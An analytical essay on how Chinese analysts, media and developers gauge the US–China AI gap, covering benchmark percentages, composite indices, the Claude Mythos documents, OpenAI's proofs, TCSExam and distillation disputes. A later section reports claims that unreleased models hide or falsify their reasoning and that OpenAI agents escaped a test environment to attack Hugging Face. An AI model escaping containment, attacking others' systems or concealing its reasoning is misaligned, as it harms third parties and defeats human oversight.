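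The October figure compares the best American and best Chinese scores on LiveBench, which grades models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. Phoenix Tech's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives scores of 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8 per cent of Anthropic's score, which rounds to 3.

This percentage makes more sense than Stanford's, because zero on LiveBench means that a model got nothing right. But DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of the maximum score of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 points short, so it would be equally accurate to say that the Chinese model's shortfall was 14 per cent larger. The 3 per cent figure compares the models' successes and the 14 per cent figure compares their failures, which probably matter more to someone who wants an agent to run unattended.

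A comparison of one leading model from each country also shifts abruptly with each release. Bloomberg Intelligence took its October measurement shortly after DeepSeek released a model, when a Chinese developer will look closest to the American leader. An American release the following month could have widened the gap again even if no Chinese company had slowed down.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), also by Cheng, reported the fall from 15 to 9 to 3 per cent and called the last figure the lowest on record. Cheng did not name LiveBench, so a reader would take the number for a general measure of performance. The article and the other Chinese accounts of the October report all leave out June's 6 per cent, which suggests that Bloomberg's account had already omitted it.

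The Chinese accounts differ more in how they handle the cautions. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the series, warned that such rankings change and that a high place does not guarantee profits. Guancha.cn's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) kept both warnings and added his view that the Chinese AI industry might not make a profit until 2030. Phoenix Tech also kept both warnings, but Cheng left them out. Phoenix Tech pointed out that *only* three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, while Guancha.cn presented the same count as another sign of Chinese progress.

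Cheng's article promotes China's progress but also covers its weaknesses. It quotes Yu Xiaohui, by then CAICT's former president, on Chinese models' shortcomings in demanding reasoning and tool use, and the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie on the need to catch up in advanced chips and basic AI architecture. The article cites Bloomberg and Stanford for figures on how close China has come, but relies entirely on Chinese experts for the weaknesses.

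### Money and composite scores

Foreign figures also show American strengths, especially in investment. The Index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, so the 23-fold ratio that Cai Cuihong cites implies a Chinese figure of about $12 billion. Cai says the ratio omits government funds, which the Index discusses in a footnote that her centre's summary highlights. China invested about $912 billion through such funds between 2000 and 2023, an estimated $184 billion of it in AI.

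Counting these funds does not remove the American lead. The $184 billion covers 24 years, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Even if China had spent the whole sum in 2025, on top of its $12 billion of private investment, American private investment would still have been almost one and a half times as large. (This rough check ignores American public money and anything the Chinese funds have invested since 2023.)

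Cheng's April article compares American private investment with China's "disclosed total", a phrase that hides the missing public funds. Although the omission understates China's spending, it strengthens Cheng's argument that American financial power no longer buys a decisive technological edge, because Chinese developers then seem to have almost caught up on one twenty-third of the money.

Some researchers combine investment, model performance and other measures in a single national score. Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, give the United States 68.1 out of 100 and China 59.4. For each indicator they fix a low and a high anchor value in advance and place the country between them. They then weight seven groups of indicators, using a mixture of expert judgement and data:

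| Dimension | Weight (maximum points) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 9.98 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.03 | 8.72 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.15 | 6.91 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Technical performance, the only dimension that directly concerns how good the models are, counts for 15 per cent of the total score. The United States earns 86 per cent of the available points there and China 67 per cent, a much wider gap than the one between their total scores. China's lead in social impact, which includes how widely people use AI, is worth 2.9 points in the total and almost exactly cancels the American lead in technical performance.

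The size of the American lead depends heavily on the weights. If Li and Yin had moved policy's 10 per cent weight to social impact, the lead would have shrunk from 8.7 points to just over 2. Neither category has an obviously correct weight, because a country's AI legislation and its citizens' use of mobile payments have no common unit. Such a composite index can help a government decide where to spend money, but it is a poor guide to how far ahead American models are.

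Li and Yin's composite is also not independent evidence of an American lead, because it takes several figures from earlier editions of Stanford's Index. These include the count of 40 notable American models against 15 Chinese in 2024, which Li and Yin cite for technical performance. A Chinese reader who finds the same American lead in both is therefore partly seeing the same data twice. Li and Yin also acknowledge that their index does not fully capture the surge in foundation models during 2024.

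### Why foreign figures carry weight

Fudan's summary attributes the Index's standing to its data, its long record and its steering committee, which includes experts from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the OECD. A simpler reason is probably that an American university has no obvious motive to exaggerate Chinese progress, so its finding that the gap has closed is more convincing, especially to foreigners, than the same finding from a Chinese ministry's institute. Foreign platforms also publish scores for named models every week. CAICT releases far fewer from Fangsheng, so a journalist in Beijing who needs a score the same day will find one on Arena or LiveBench.

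That reasoning justifies trusting the votes and scores, but not whatever a newspaper concludes from them. Stanford's name can lend authority to a claim that Stanford never made, such as Shen and Dong's comprehensive gap.

Flattering figures seem to spread easily. Ruan Jiaqi's Guancha.cn story on the 3 per cent gap was on the portal Sina by 8 a.m. on October 6 and on Phoenix's portal by noon. Cheng's October article cited two favourable foreign estimates but not the assessment by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder reports that the Center judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to have only matched an American model released eight months earlier.

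But American and European outlets repeated the 2.7 per cent figure just as eagerly, because a small, surprising number makes a good headline anywhere. The Next Web (2026) compared the figure with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points from 2023, which came from benchmarks with different scales, and wrote that the gap had "collapsed".

Chinese publications also report rankings in which Chinese models trail American ones. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), published by the technology outlet TMTPost in December, the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng asks why American models have pulled ahead again. He starts from Artificial Analysis's composite index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came 12th. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth before the firm revised its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished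 questions. Qi argues that the new tests are fairer, because what matters now is whether a model can finish complex work on its own, and that the older tests may have understated the gap.

Three weeks before that revision, Cheng had cited Artificial Analysis as evidence that Chinese models were close to the frontier. Two articles are too few to show whether Chinese media favour good news. Testing this properly would mean following the same outlets over a year and counting how often they report a given ranking when Chinese models rise in it and when they fall.

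## What Chinese analysts infer from American papers, system cards and leaks

Chinese analysts rely on leaks and what American companies publish to judge unreleased American models, because public rankings provide little information about such models.

In a 2021 study for CSET, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang trace China's organised reading of foreign science to statutes of 1958 and put its workforce at about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. The system helped China develop nuclear weapons. Chinese intelligence agencies turn to open sources first, whereas American agencies mostly use them to support secret reporting. China monitors foreign literature to acquire technology as well as to assess it. Hannas and Chang (2019) describe this monitoring as one part of a technology acquisition programme that also includes sending students abroad and inviting foreign experts to China.

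The 2021 study covers all the sciences and the 2019 study covers AI, but both predate ChatGPT, and little is public about how the system handles AI now. CAICT's annual report, which draws on Meta, Google and Epoch AI, gives some idea of the method. But most published Chinese interpretations of American AI documents come from technology media, consultants and security researchers outside the government.

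### Claude Mythos Preview on paper

In April 2026, Chinese analysts received a large set of documents about a model they could not test. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from the public. Selected partners got a limited version for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, names eleven of these partners, none of them Chinese. They include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation.

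Anthropic also published a system card, a technical article by its security testers and a price. Chinese analysts had two leaks as well. Fortune had reported on internal product documents, and in late March Anthropic had accidentally released nearly 2,000 source files, containing more than 500,000 lines of code, from its programming agent, Claude Code.

The security article worried specialists most. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and written a fix for it. The technology outlet X.PIN asked an anonymous security researcher, "Wen'an", what this meant for ordinary people. Wen'an thought the published flaws were not severe enough to let attackers empty people's Alipay accounts. Wen'an considered it more important that a model had found new flaws with its own knowledge and no special tools, because this meant a serious attack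 would soon require much less skill. Wen'an also joked that half the people in internet security should jump into a river if everything in the article was true.

A flaw that Mythos found in FFmpeg is good evidence that the model can find such flaws, because the code is public and its maintainers can confirm the problem. It does not show how often Mythos fails.

Another security specialist drew more sweeping conclusions from the same documents in an essay. Clark (2026), in *China is terrified of Anthropic's Mythos*, posted a machine translation of it to an online forum without naming the specialist. The essay notes that Mythos found flaws in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and that China's home-grown operating systems and government clouds also contain a lot of open-source code. The specialist concludes that an American adversary could search that code, hoard the flaws and use them against power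 grids and banks in a crisis. The overlap in code is a real weakness, but Anthropic's documents contain no evidence that anyone in the American government planned to exploit it. The specialist also puts the cost of a top-grade attack tool at about $50, but doesn't say whether that includes failed attempts. If it doesn't, and only one attempt in a hundred works, the true cost would be about $5,000.

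China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC focused on Glasswing's list of partners. They inferred that these partners would improve their defences faster than Chinese security companies, which would have to find and repair the same flaws alone. This is only partly right, because anyone in China can install a repair once the maintainers of open-source software publish it. Chinese companies still lack the early warning, and that can matter a great deal. The specialist whom Clark translated writes that Mythos can turn a published repair into a working attack in less than a day, while many Chinese organisations install repairs once a month.

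Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, argued from the price of Mythos that Anthropic had opened a gap wide enough to need a new price band. Anthropic planned to charge its partners $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output once they had used up $100 million of free credits. Cyber Zen Heart calculated that this was 67 per cent more than the price of Claude Opus 4.6, which it gave as $15 and $75. But the list price of Opus 4.6 was $5 and $25, so Mythos cost five times as much, which strengthens the account's argument. A high price may, however, reflect scarcity or the cost of running a larger model as well as greater ability.

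The leaked product documents supported the same conclusion. In them, Anthropic described a new tier called Capybara as "larger than Opus", and Cyber Zen Heart thought the new tier mattered more than any benchmark result. The description is more credible than an advertisement because Anthropic had not chosen to publish it, but a model's quality does not necessarily increase in proportion to its size.

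The Claude Code leak is weaker evidence about Mythos. A columnist for GeekPark, a technology outlet for entrepreneurs, quoted the security researcher Aaron Turner, who thought the leak had shortened the time adversaries would need to replicate America's advantage. Claude Code is the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. A competitor could learn from it how to build a better agent, but it doesn't contain the model's parameters or show how the model was trained.

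### Belief and suspicion

ChinaTalk found few Chinese observers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos, although some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI" because of the views of Anthropic's chief executive. The newsletter chose which pieces to translate, but those pieces support its impression. The writers largely accepted the claimed abilities and disagreed about the company's motives.

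GeekPark's columnist defended withholding the model as a high-stakes bet on responsible AI, but admitted nobody yet knew whether it was the right decision. Wen'an also thought giving large companies a head start was sensible. Cyber Zen Heart saw genuine concern about safety, but also an attempt to gain pricing power before a possible share listing. Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for company founders, was the most cynical. It imagined Anthropic warning the world about hostile hackers and then selling protection to companies that shared its values.

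Anthropic could have had a commercial motive and still told the truth. Google and Microsoft had access to the model and have their own security teams, so gross exaggeration would have been risky. The incentive to impress probably affected which results Anthropic described more than how accurately it described them. Accurate reports of a model's most spectacular discoveries can still lead readers to overestimate its ordinary performance.

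Official documents also contain plain mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. A day later, the company removed a quotation attributed to Mythos that Opus 4.6 had produced. It also renamed its internal version of a capability index to distinguish it from the public leaderboard. An analyst in Beijing working from the first version could easily have compared Anthropic's internal scores with other companies' public ones.

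### Founder Park's argument

Founder Park also made the most ambitious inference from the Mythos documents, about whether anyone could still catch up. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Since ChatGPT appeared, people have assumed that developers will sell their best models widely and cheaply.
2. A model with a rare and dangerous ability may earn more if its developer sells it only to selected customers.
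3. If developers stop selling their best models to the public, trailing companies can no longer distil them.
4. Trailing companies also find it harder to learn how good the best models are and how they solve problems, especially as developers become more secretive to prevent leaks.
5. The belief that Chinese companies will soon catch up comes from a few years in which the best models were on sale, so it may not survive the change.

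Founder Park said all this would happen only if a "spiral" of improvement took hold, by which it seems to mean a lead that helps the leader get further ahead. If progress was too slow for that, or if companies still needed public sales to make money, they would keep selling their best models.

Anthropic did so within about two months. In June it launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the two are identical except that Fable, the version for general use, limits what users can do. Zhao, Chen and Yu (2026) report that an American export-control order then forced Anthropic to suspend both models. Their note for the consulting firm Gartner, *Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务,凸显中国构建自主可控人工智能的必要性*, advises Chinese companies to build systems that do not depend on any single model. One person whom Fortune (2026) interviewed expected the order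 to bring Chinese open-weight models more users. A newer version, Fable 5.2, was on public sale by the autumn.

Founder Park was therefore wrong about how soon the best models would disappear from the market, at least in Anthropic's case. Its claim about what would follow is harder to test, because Chinese developers lacked a public version of the strongest Claude for only part of 2026.

At least one Chinese lab came close to Mythos in its speciality, exploiting software flaws. traeai's *什么是 Claude Mythos*, a digest of AI news, reported in early October that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had solved 12 per cent of the tasks in the ExploitBench benchmark, against 14 per cent for Claude Mythos. Zhipu took six months to get this close if the comparison was with the April model, or four if it was with Mythos 5. Fable's limits should have made this ability difficult to distil, so Zhipu probably developed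 much of it independently or learned it from weaker models.

Both ExploitBench figures come from Anthropic. The company has no commercial reason to flatter Zhipu, but it supports export controls, and a Chinese model close behind in hacking strengthens the case for them. Two figures from one benchmark also don't rule out a larger gap elsewhere.

Qi Ruifeng, the entrepreneur who asked in December why American models had pulled ahead again, revived Founder Park's argument and explained how the spiral works. He said American companies now use their best models to write training code, find faults and run experiments, and so build the next model faster. His main evidence is a November study by METR, an independent American evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since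 October 2025 as before, and thought the company's own use of AI was probably the main cause.

METR's estimate is better evidence than a leak or an announcement because an outside group saw the data and had no product to sell. Qi reports the estimate's uncertainty and adds that nobody can yet show a permanent American lead. But if METR is right about Anthropic, a Chinese company could keep improving at its old pace and still fall further behind.

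Qi also explains why access matters so much for distillation. For a programming task, the most valuable training data is often a full record of how a strong model explores the code, makes a plan, tests it and recovers from failure. The final code contains much less of this information. A developer could therefore sell a model's finished work while withholding most of what a competitor would want to learn from.

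OpenAI has apparently considered something similar. In *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026) ("AI's Oppenheimer moment"), the Chinese technology outlet Zimubang writes that some people at the company want to stop releasing models separately and offer them only inside its Codex product. Zimubang compares this to selling an automatic vegetable cutter instead of a knife. It cites an insider who says the mathematical proofs OpenAI published in October were in a sense a rehearsal, since the company released the results but not the model.

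### Proofs from a model nobody could use

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, all produced by an unreleased model. The next morning, the outlet Xinzhiyuan published *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* (2026) ("Mathematical big bang!"), which expressed amazement but also complained that OpenAI had given no warning and skipped peer review. A week later, TMTPost's *AI一次甩出722篇数学论文，25位菲尔兹奖得主坐不住了* focused on the work of checking the manuscripts. It quoted the Fields medallist James Maynard on a "tsunami" approaching mathematics, and reported that another medallist, Hugo Duminil-Copin, had warned about the huge amount of verification ahead.

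Such proofs are the best documentary evidence that Chinese analysts have about an unreleased model. Software can check each step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, so readers do not need to trust OpenAI. They can also build on the work. In *我用一套原创Benchmark，帮OpenAI的数学证明省去1/3代码*, Liu Bike and Wang Zhaoyang (2026) describe using their own benchmark to remove a third of the code from one of OpenAI's proofs.

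Readers cannot tell from a collection of finished proofs how many problems the model failed to solve or how much computing power each success took. OpenAI also chose a field that suits it. Zimubang cites the mathematician Terence Tao's point that in almost every subject except mathematics, AI makes errors nobody can verify, and concludes that AI companies will have their least disputed successes in mathematics. A model that proves theorems well may be less reliable at work that no program can check.

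The most substantial Chinese response was an examination. On November 5, five researchers from Moonshot, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute published TCSExam, a test of research in theoretical computer science. They included Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Zimubang's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026) ("Andrew Yao and Yang Zhilin join forces, and mathematicians breathe a sigh of relief") explains the design. The exam has 100 tasks, and a model gets up to 12 hours for each attempt:

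- In 20 tasks, the model must prove a recently published theorem in Lean, without internet access.
- In 30, it writes a program that solves a whole class of problems, again without internet access.
- In 20, it constructs a mathematical object, such as a network with as many links as possible under certain rules. A score above 100 per cent means that it beat the published record.
- In the last 30, it must prove or disprove a conjecture that was open when the researchers chose it. It may search the internet.

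The first three groups contribute up to about 30 points each to the total and the conjectures 10. The researchers gave the full exam to eight released models, and these five came out on top:

| Model | Theorems | Programs | Constructions | Open conjectures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.0% | 64.7% | 104.9% | 0.0% | 71.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 38.3% | 54.1% | 98.6% | 1.1% | 57.4 |
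| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 11.7% | 48.7% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 6.7% | 53.1% | 91.8% | 5.6% | 46.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 5.0% | 49.1% | 97.7% | 0.0% | 45.5 |

Moonshot helped to set an exam that an OpenAI model won, with Moonshot's own models second and third. The Chinese models almost kept up in constructions but fell far behind in proofs. The researchers published the questions and scoring software for others to check.

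DeepSeek and Kimi K3.1 Pro together made six successful submissions on the open conjectures, but these covered only two of the 30. In every case the model had found OpenAI's published counterexample online and rewritten it in the required format. OpenAI had released its solutions after the researchers set the questions and before these two models took the exam.

No model solved a conjecture by itself, which Zimubang's headline presents as a relief for mathematicians. But the exam covered only released models, so it offers no reassurance about the unreleased one that had alarmed them. The two accidental answers give a rough measure of OpenAI's private work. Chinese researchers had picked 30 open conjectures for their own purposes, and within weeks OpenAI had published solutions to at least two of them, while GPT-6 Astra, its released model, solved none. Two out of 30 is about 7 per cent, and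 this is a minimum because OpenAI may never have tried the others. It may also have used far more than 12 hours of computing on each solution.

TCSExam also shows that a published proof can help a trailing model. Without hints, Kimi K3 proved three of the 20 theorems in up to three attempts each. It proved four when given the intermediate results and seven when also given an explanation of the proof's idea. An earlier version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved zero, two and six, respectively. The models received these hints during an exam, so the results do not prove that training on OpenAI's manuscripts would improve a Chinese model as much. But Founder Park seems to exaggerate when it fears that trailing companies would have nothing to learn from, at least in a field where the leaders publish their reasoning.

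Coverage of later results was more cautious. At the end of October, Jiqizhixin's *OpenAI掀翻计算机科学30年基石，还解决了挂谷猜想* (2026) reported that OpenAI "claimed" to have refuted an assumption that computer scientists had widely believed for almost 30 years. It added that the two researchers who had first proposed the assumption were organising colleagues to examine the work.

### Anonymous reports of stronger models

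On November 24, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. They described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's ability to control it. Chinese outlets covered the story within hours, but gave readers rather different versions of it.

IT Home's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026) stayed close to the original. IT Home wrote that the unreleased models were very difficult, if not impossible, to control, that some insiders thought the problem solvable, and that the models had not yet surpassed human intelligence in almost every field. It also cited public evidence of their strength, including OpenAI's proofs and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician had obtained with an unreleased version of Claude.

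Xinzhiyuan's *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧* (2026) said that the models were completely beyond human control. It also repeated a blogger's rumour that Anthropic had two new models and that the coming leap in ability would be much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Xinzhiyuan insisted that this was not speculation, citing the Axios report of employees' fears about releasing a model. Those fears do not confirm the blogger's estimate of the model's ability, but readers may take the two as separate sources for the same claim.

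Zimubang made the fullest case. It combined the proofs with the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked after escaping a test environment. The break-in is unusually credible evidence of ability, because it embarrassed OpenAI and the victim was another company. It is weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells. As Zimubang explains, testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability, so the result does not show whether those safeguards would have stopped the attack.

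Zimubang's evidence that the models deceive their supervisors is weaker. Insiders told Axios that some unreleased models hide or falsify their reasoning. To support this, Zimubang cites the system card for GPT-6 Astra. That model could control its written reasoning on instruction in 60.9 per cent of tests, up from 16.1 per cent for an earlier model. But a model that can disguise its reasoning when asked will not necessarily do so on its own.

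Chinese scepticism was more visible in November than in April. In *“模型太强而不敢发布”？OpenAI、Anthropic内部安全争议升温* (2026), an article carried by state radio's website, the financial outlet Yicai reported that some members of the public regarded the warnings as repetitive self-praise. Anonymous employees may have their own reasons to stress the danger, such as wanting their company to slow down. But neither company disputed that stronger models existed in the replies Yicai reported. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements might delay releases, and Anthropic's said keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

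Yicai suggested that greater openness about research might do more for public trust than further warnings. It described one such attempt on November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training measurements and proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, to track progress and set common limits. Yicai gave values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and wrote that models below 0.8 had begun to show breakthrough abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

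These numbers cannot be perplexities in the usual sense:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect model would give each a probability of 1 and have a perplexity of 1, so no model can score 0.91. The figures may be logarithms, which would make the perplexities about 2.7 for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.2 at the threshold. To compare its own model with OpenAI's, a Chinese developer would need to know which formula OpenAI used and run its model on the same text, because any model predicts some texts much better than others.

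## What Chinese users and developers learn by using American models

Chinese analysts need documents to judge American models they cannot use, but many Chinese programmers and researchers know the released ones from using them at work. Many of them prefer Claude, although it is officially unavailable in China. Anthropic also refuses to sell it to Chinese-controlled companies based elsewhere. Its reason, given in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), is that the law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

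### How widely programmers use Claude and what they think of it

ChinaTalk found no official count of Claude's users in China, but it did find many social media posts about the model. Osawa writes in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Anthropic has "quietly flourished" in China, at both large technology companies and start-ups. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* names Ant Financial and ByteDance among the companies using Claude Code.

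Surveys give only limited evidence of how Chinese developers use American models. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), by the software company JetBrains, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers about the tools they used at work. Claude Code's share was 39 per cent worldwide and 47 per cent in the United States, but the paper gives no figure for China. It reports that the share of Chinese developers using Cursor, another American coding tool, fell from 28 per cent in January 2026 to 16 per cent by the summer. This does not necessarily mean they switched to Chinese tools, because Cursor also lost a third of its share worldwide over the same months, while Claude Code's share more than doubled.

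The consulting firm IDC puts the share of Alibaba's Qoder in the Chinese market for AI coding tools at 47.6 per cent. Jeffrey Ding, who cites the figure in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), suspects that IDC surveyed companies and so counted the tools employers provide, whether or not programmers use them. He translates a supporting post from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, whose author, apparently an industry insider, wrote that companies had ignored their staff's use of Claude Code or even paid for it, and that programmers at companies that make Chinese coding tools rarely used those tools. In January 2026 the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai and found none who used a Chinese coding tool, though she acknowledged that confirmation bias may have affected her finding.

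Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. In the same article, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones and that the gap is obvious in software development.

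These preferences are good evidence that Claude is better at programming, because these users could download a strong Chinese model for free, yet they put up with suspended accounts to use an American one. The preferences are little evidence of how much better Claude is, since the trouble may be worth it whether the tool saves an hour a week or a day. Some users may also prefer the Claude Code software to its Chinese equivalents, whatever they think of the model inside it.

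### What repeated queries reveal

People who give a model similar tasks every day learn where it is reliable, how it goes wrong, how it presents its reasoning, how long it takes and what it costs. They learn this about their own work, whereas a benchmark score is an average over questions someone else chose.

How precisely they know it depends on how often they ask. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of tasks and an observer tries *n* of them, the typical error in the observed success rate is:

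typical error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a model succeeds 70 per cent of the time, an estimate of its success rate from 100 attempts has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 attempts, the error falls to about 0.5 points. A programmer who makes 100 requests has roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000, while a company that makes 150,000 requests should see it about 150 times.

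Users cannot learn how a developer trained a model by querying it, however many queries they send, because different data and different amounts of computing power can lead to similar answers. Price and speed are ambiguous clues. A fast model may be small or may run on better chips, and a low-priced one may be efficiently engineered or sold at a loss. Users can infer that a model's unreleased successor is probably better, but they cannot learn anything else about it by querying the current model.

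Some Chinese users may not be querying the model they think they are. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers, most by researchers in places with restricted access, such as China. They examined 24 model connections sold by three of the services. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model from patterns in its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version.

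Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through unofficial services. If a Chinese model scored 70 per cent on the same questions, a researcher who relied on one of the unofficial services would put it about 33 points ahead of Gemini, when it was actually about 14 points behind.

### What a developer learns from distillation

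A developer that distils a stronger model improves its own and also gathers a detailed record of what the stronger one can do. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The developer looks for tasks on which the stronger model beats its own, which gives it a map of the gap.
2. It collects the stronger model's answers and throws out the bad ones, so it learns how often that model fails.
3. It trains its own model on the remaining answers and tests it again. If a gap persists, the stronger model probably benefits from something the answers do not carry, such as greater size or more reinforcement learning. The developer cannot tell which.

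Some Chinese researchers have openly described training models on the output of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described scoring and refining material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then training smaller models on it.

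Anthropic accuses four Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a far larger scale. In February it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to American senators, reported in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

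| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

Anthropic dates the Alibaba campaign from April 22 to June 5, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day.

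If Anthropic is right, the abilities that Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba targeted reflect their assessment of American AI. All three concentrated on programming and agents, presumably because they thought they could learn most from Claude in those areas. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so it could have compared the old and new models on its own tasks within days.

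DeepSeek's approach revealed less about how Claude works. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Such explanations make good training material, but they may not match how Claude reached the answer.

### The dispute over distillation

On September 8, 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added StepFun and Zhipu to the four companies that Anthropic had accused. The three American agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on models. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of data obtained this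 way.

At least one detail in the advisory is wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1 and V3, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The mistake does not refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which American models were used to train which Chinese ones.

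China says accusations that its companies steal American AI are groundless, Fortune (2026) reports. Chinese regulators apparently took a softer line in private when American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

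Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but it objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission, which its terms forbid. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that many people in China saw the February accusations as hypocritical. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The comparison is imperfect because a company that publishes an open-weight model invites others to build on it.

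The sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs have published genuine innovations (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

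Anthropic and Chinese developers both have an interest in how much Chinese progress is credited to American models. Anthropic argues that this progress depends heavily on American models and so does not prove that export controls have failed, while Chinese developers want credit for their own work. The number of exchanges with American models does not show how much a developer gained from them. Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek only about 1 per cent as many exchanges as to MiniMax, yet in October a DeepSeek model came within 3 per cent of the American leader on LiveBench. Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's traffic, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers, which only the developers could do.

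If distillation is the main cause, Chinese models will tend to stay some months behind whatever American companies sell, and Founder Park was right to worry about companies withholding their best models. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned in 2024 that developers who relied too much on distillation would come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs. If distillation is only one of several causes, losing access to American models would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

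### The refused request for Mythos

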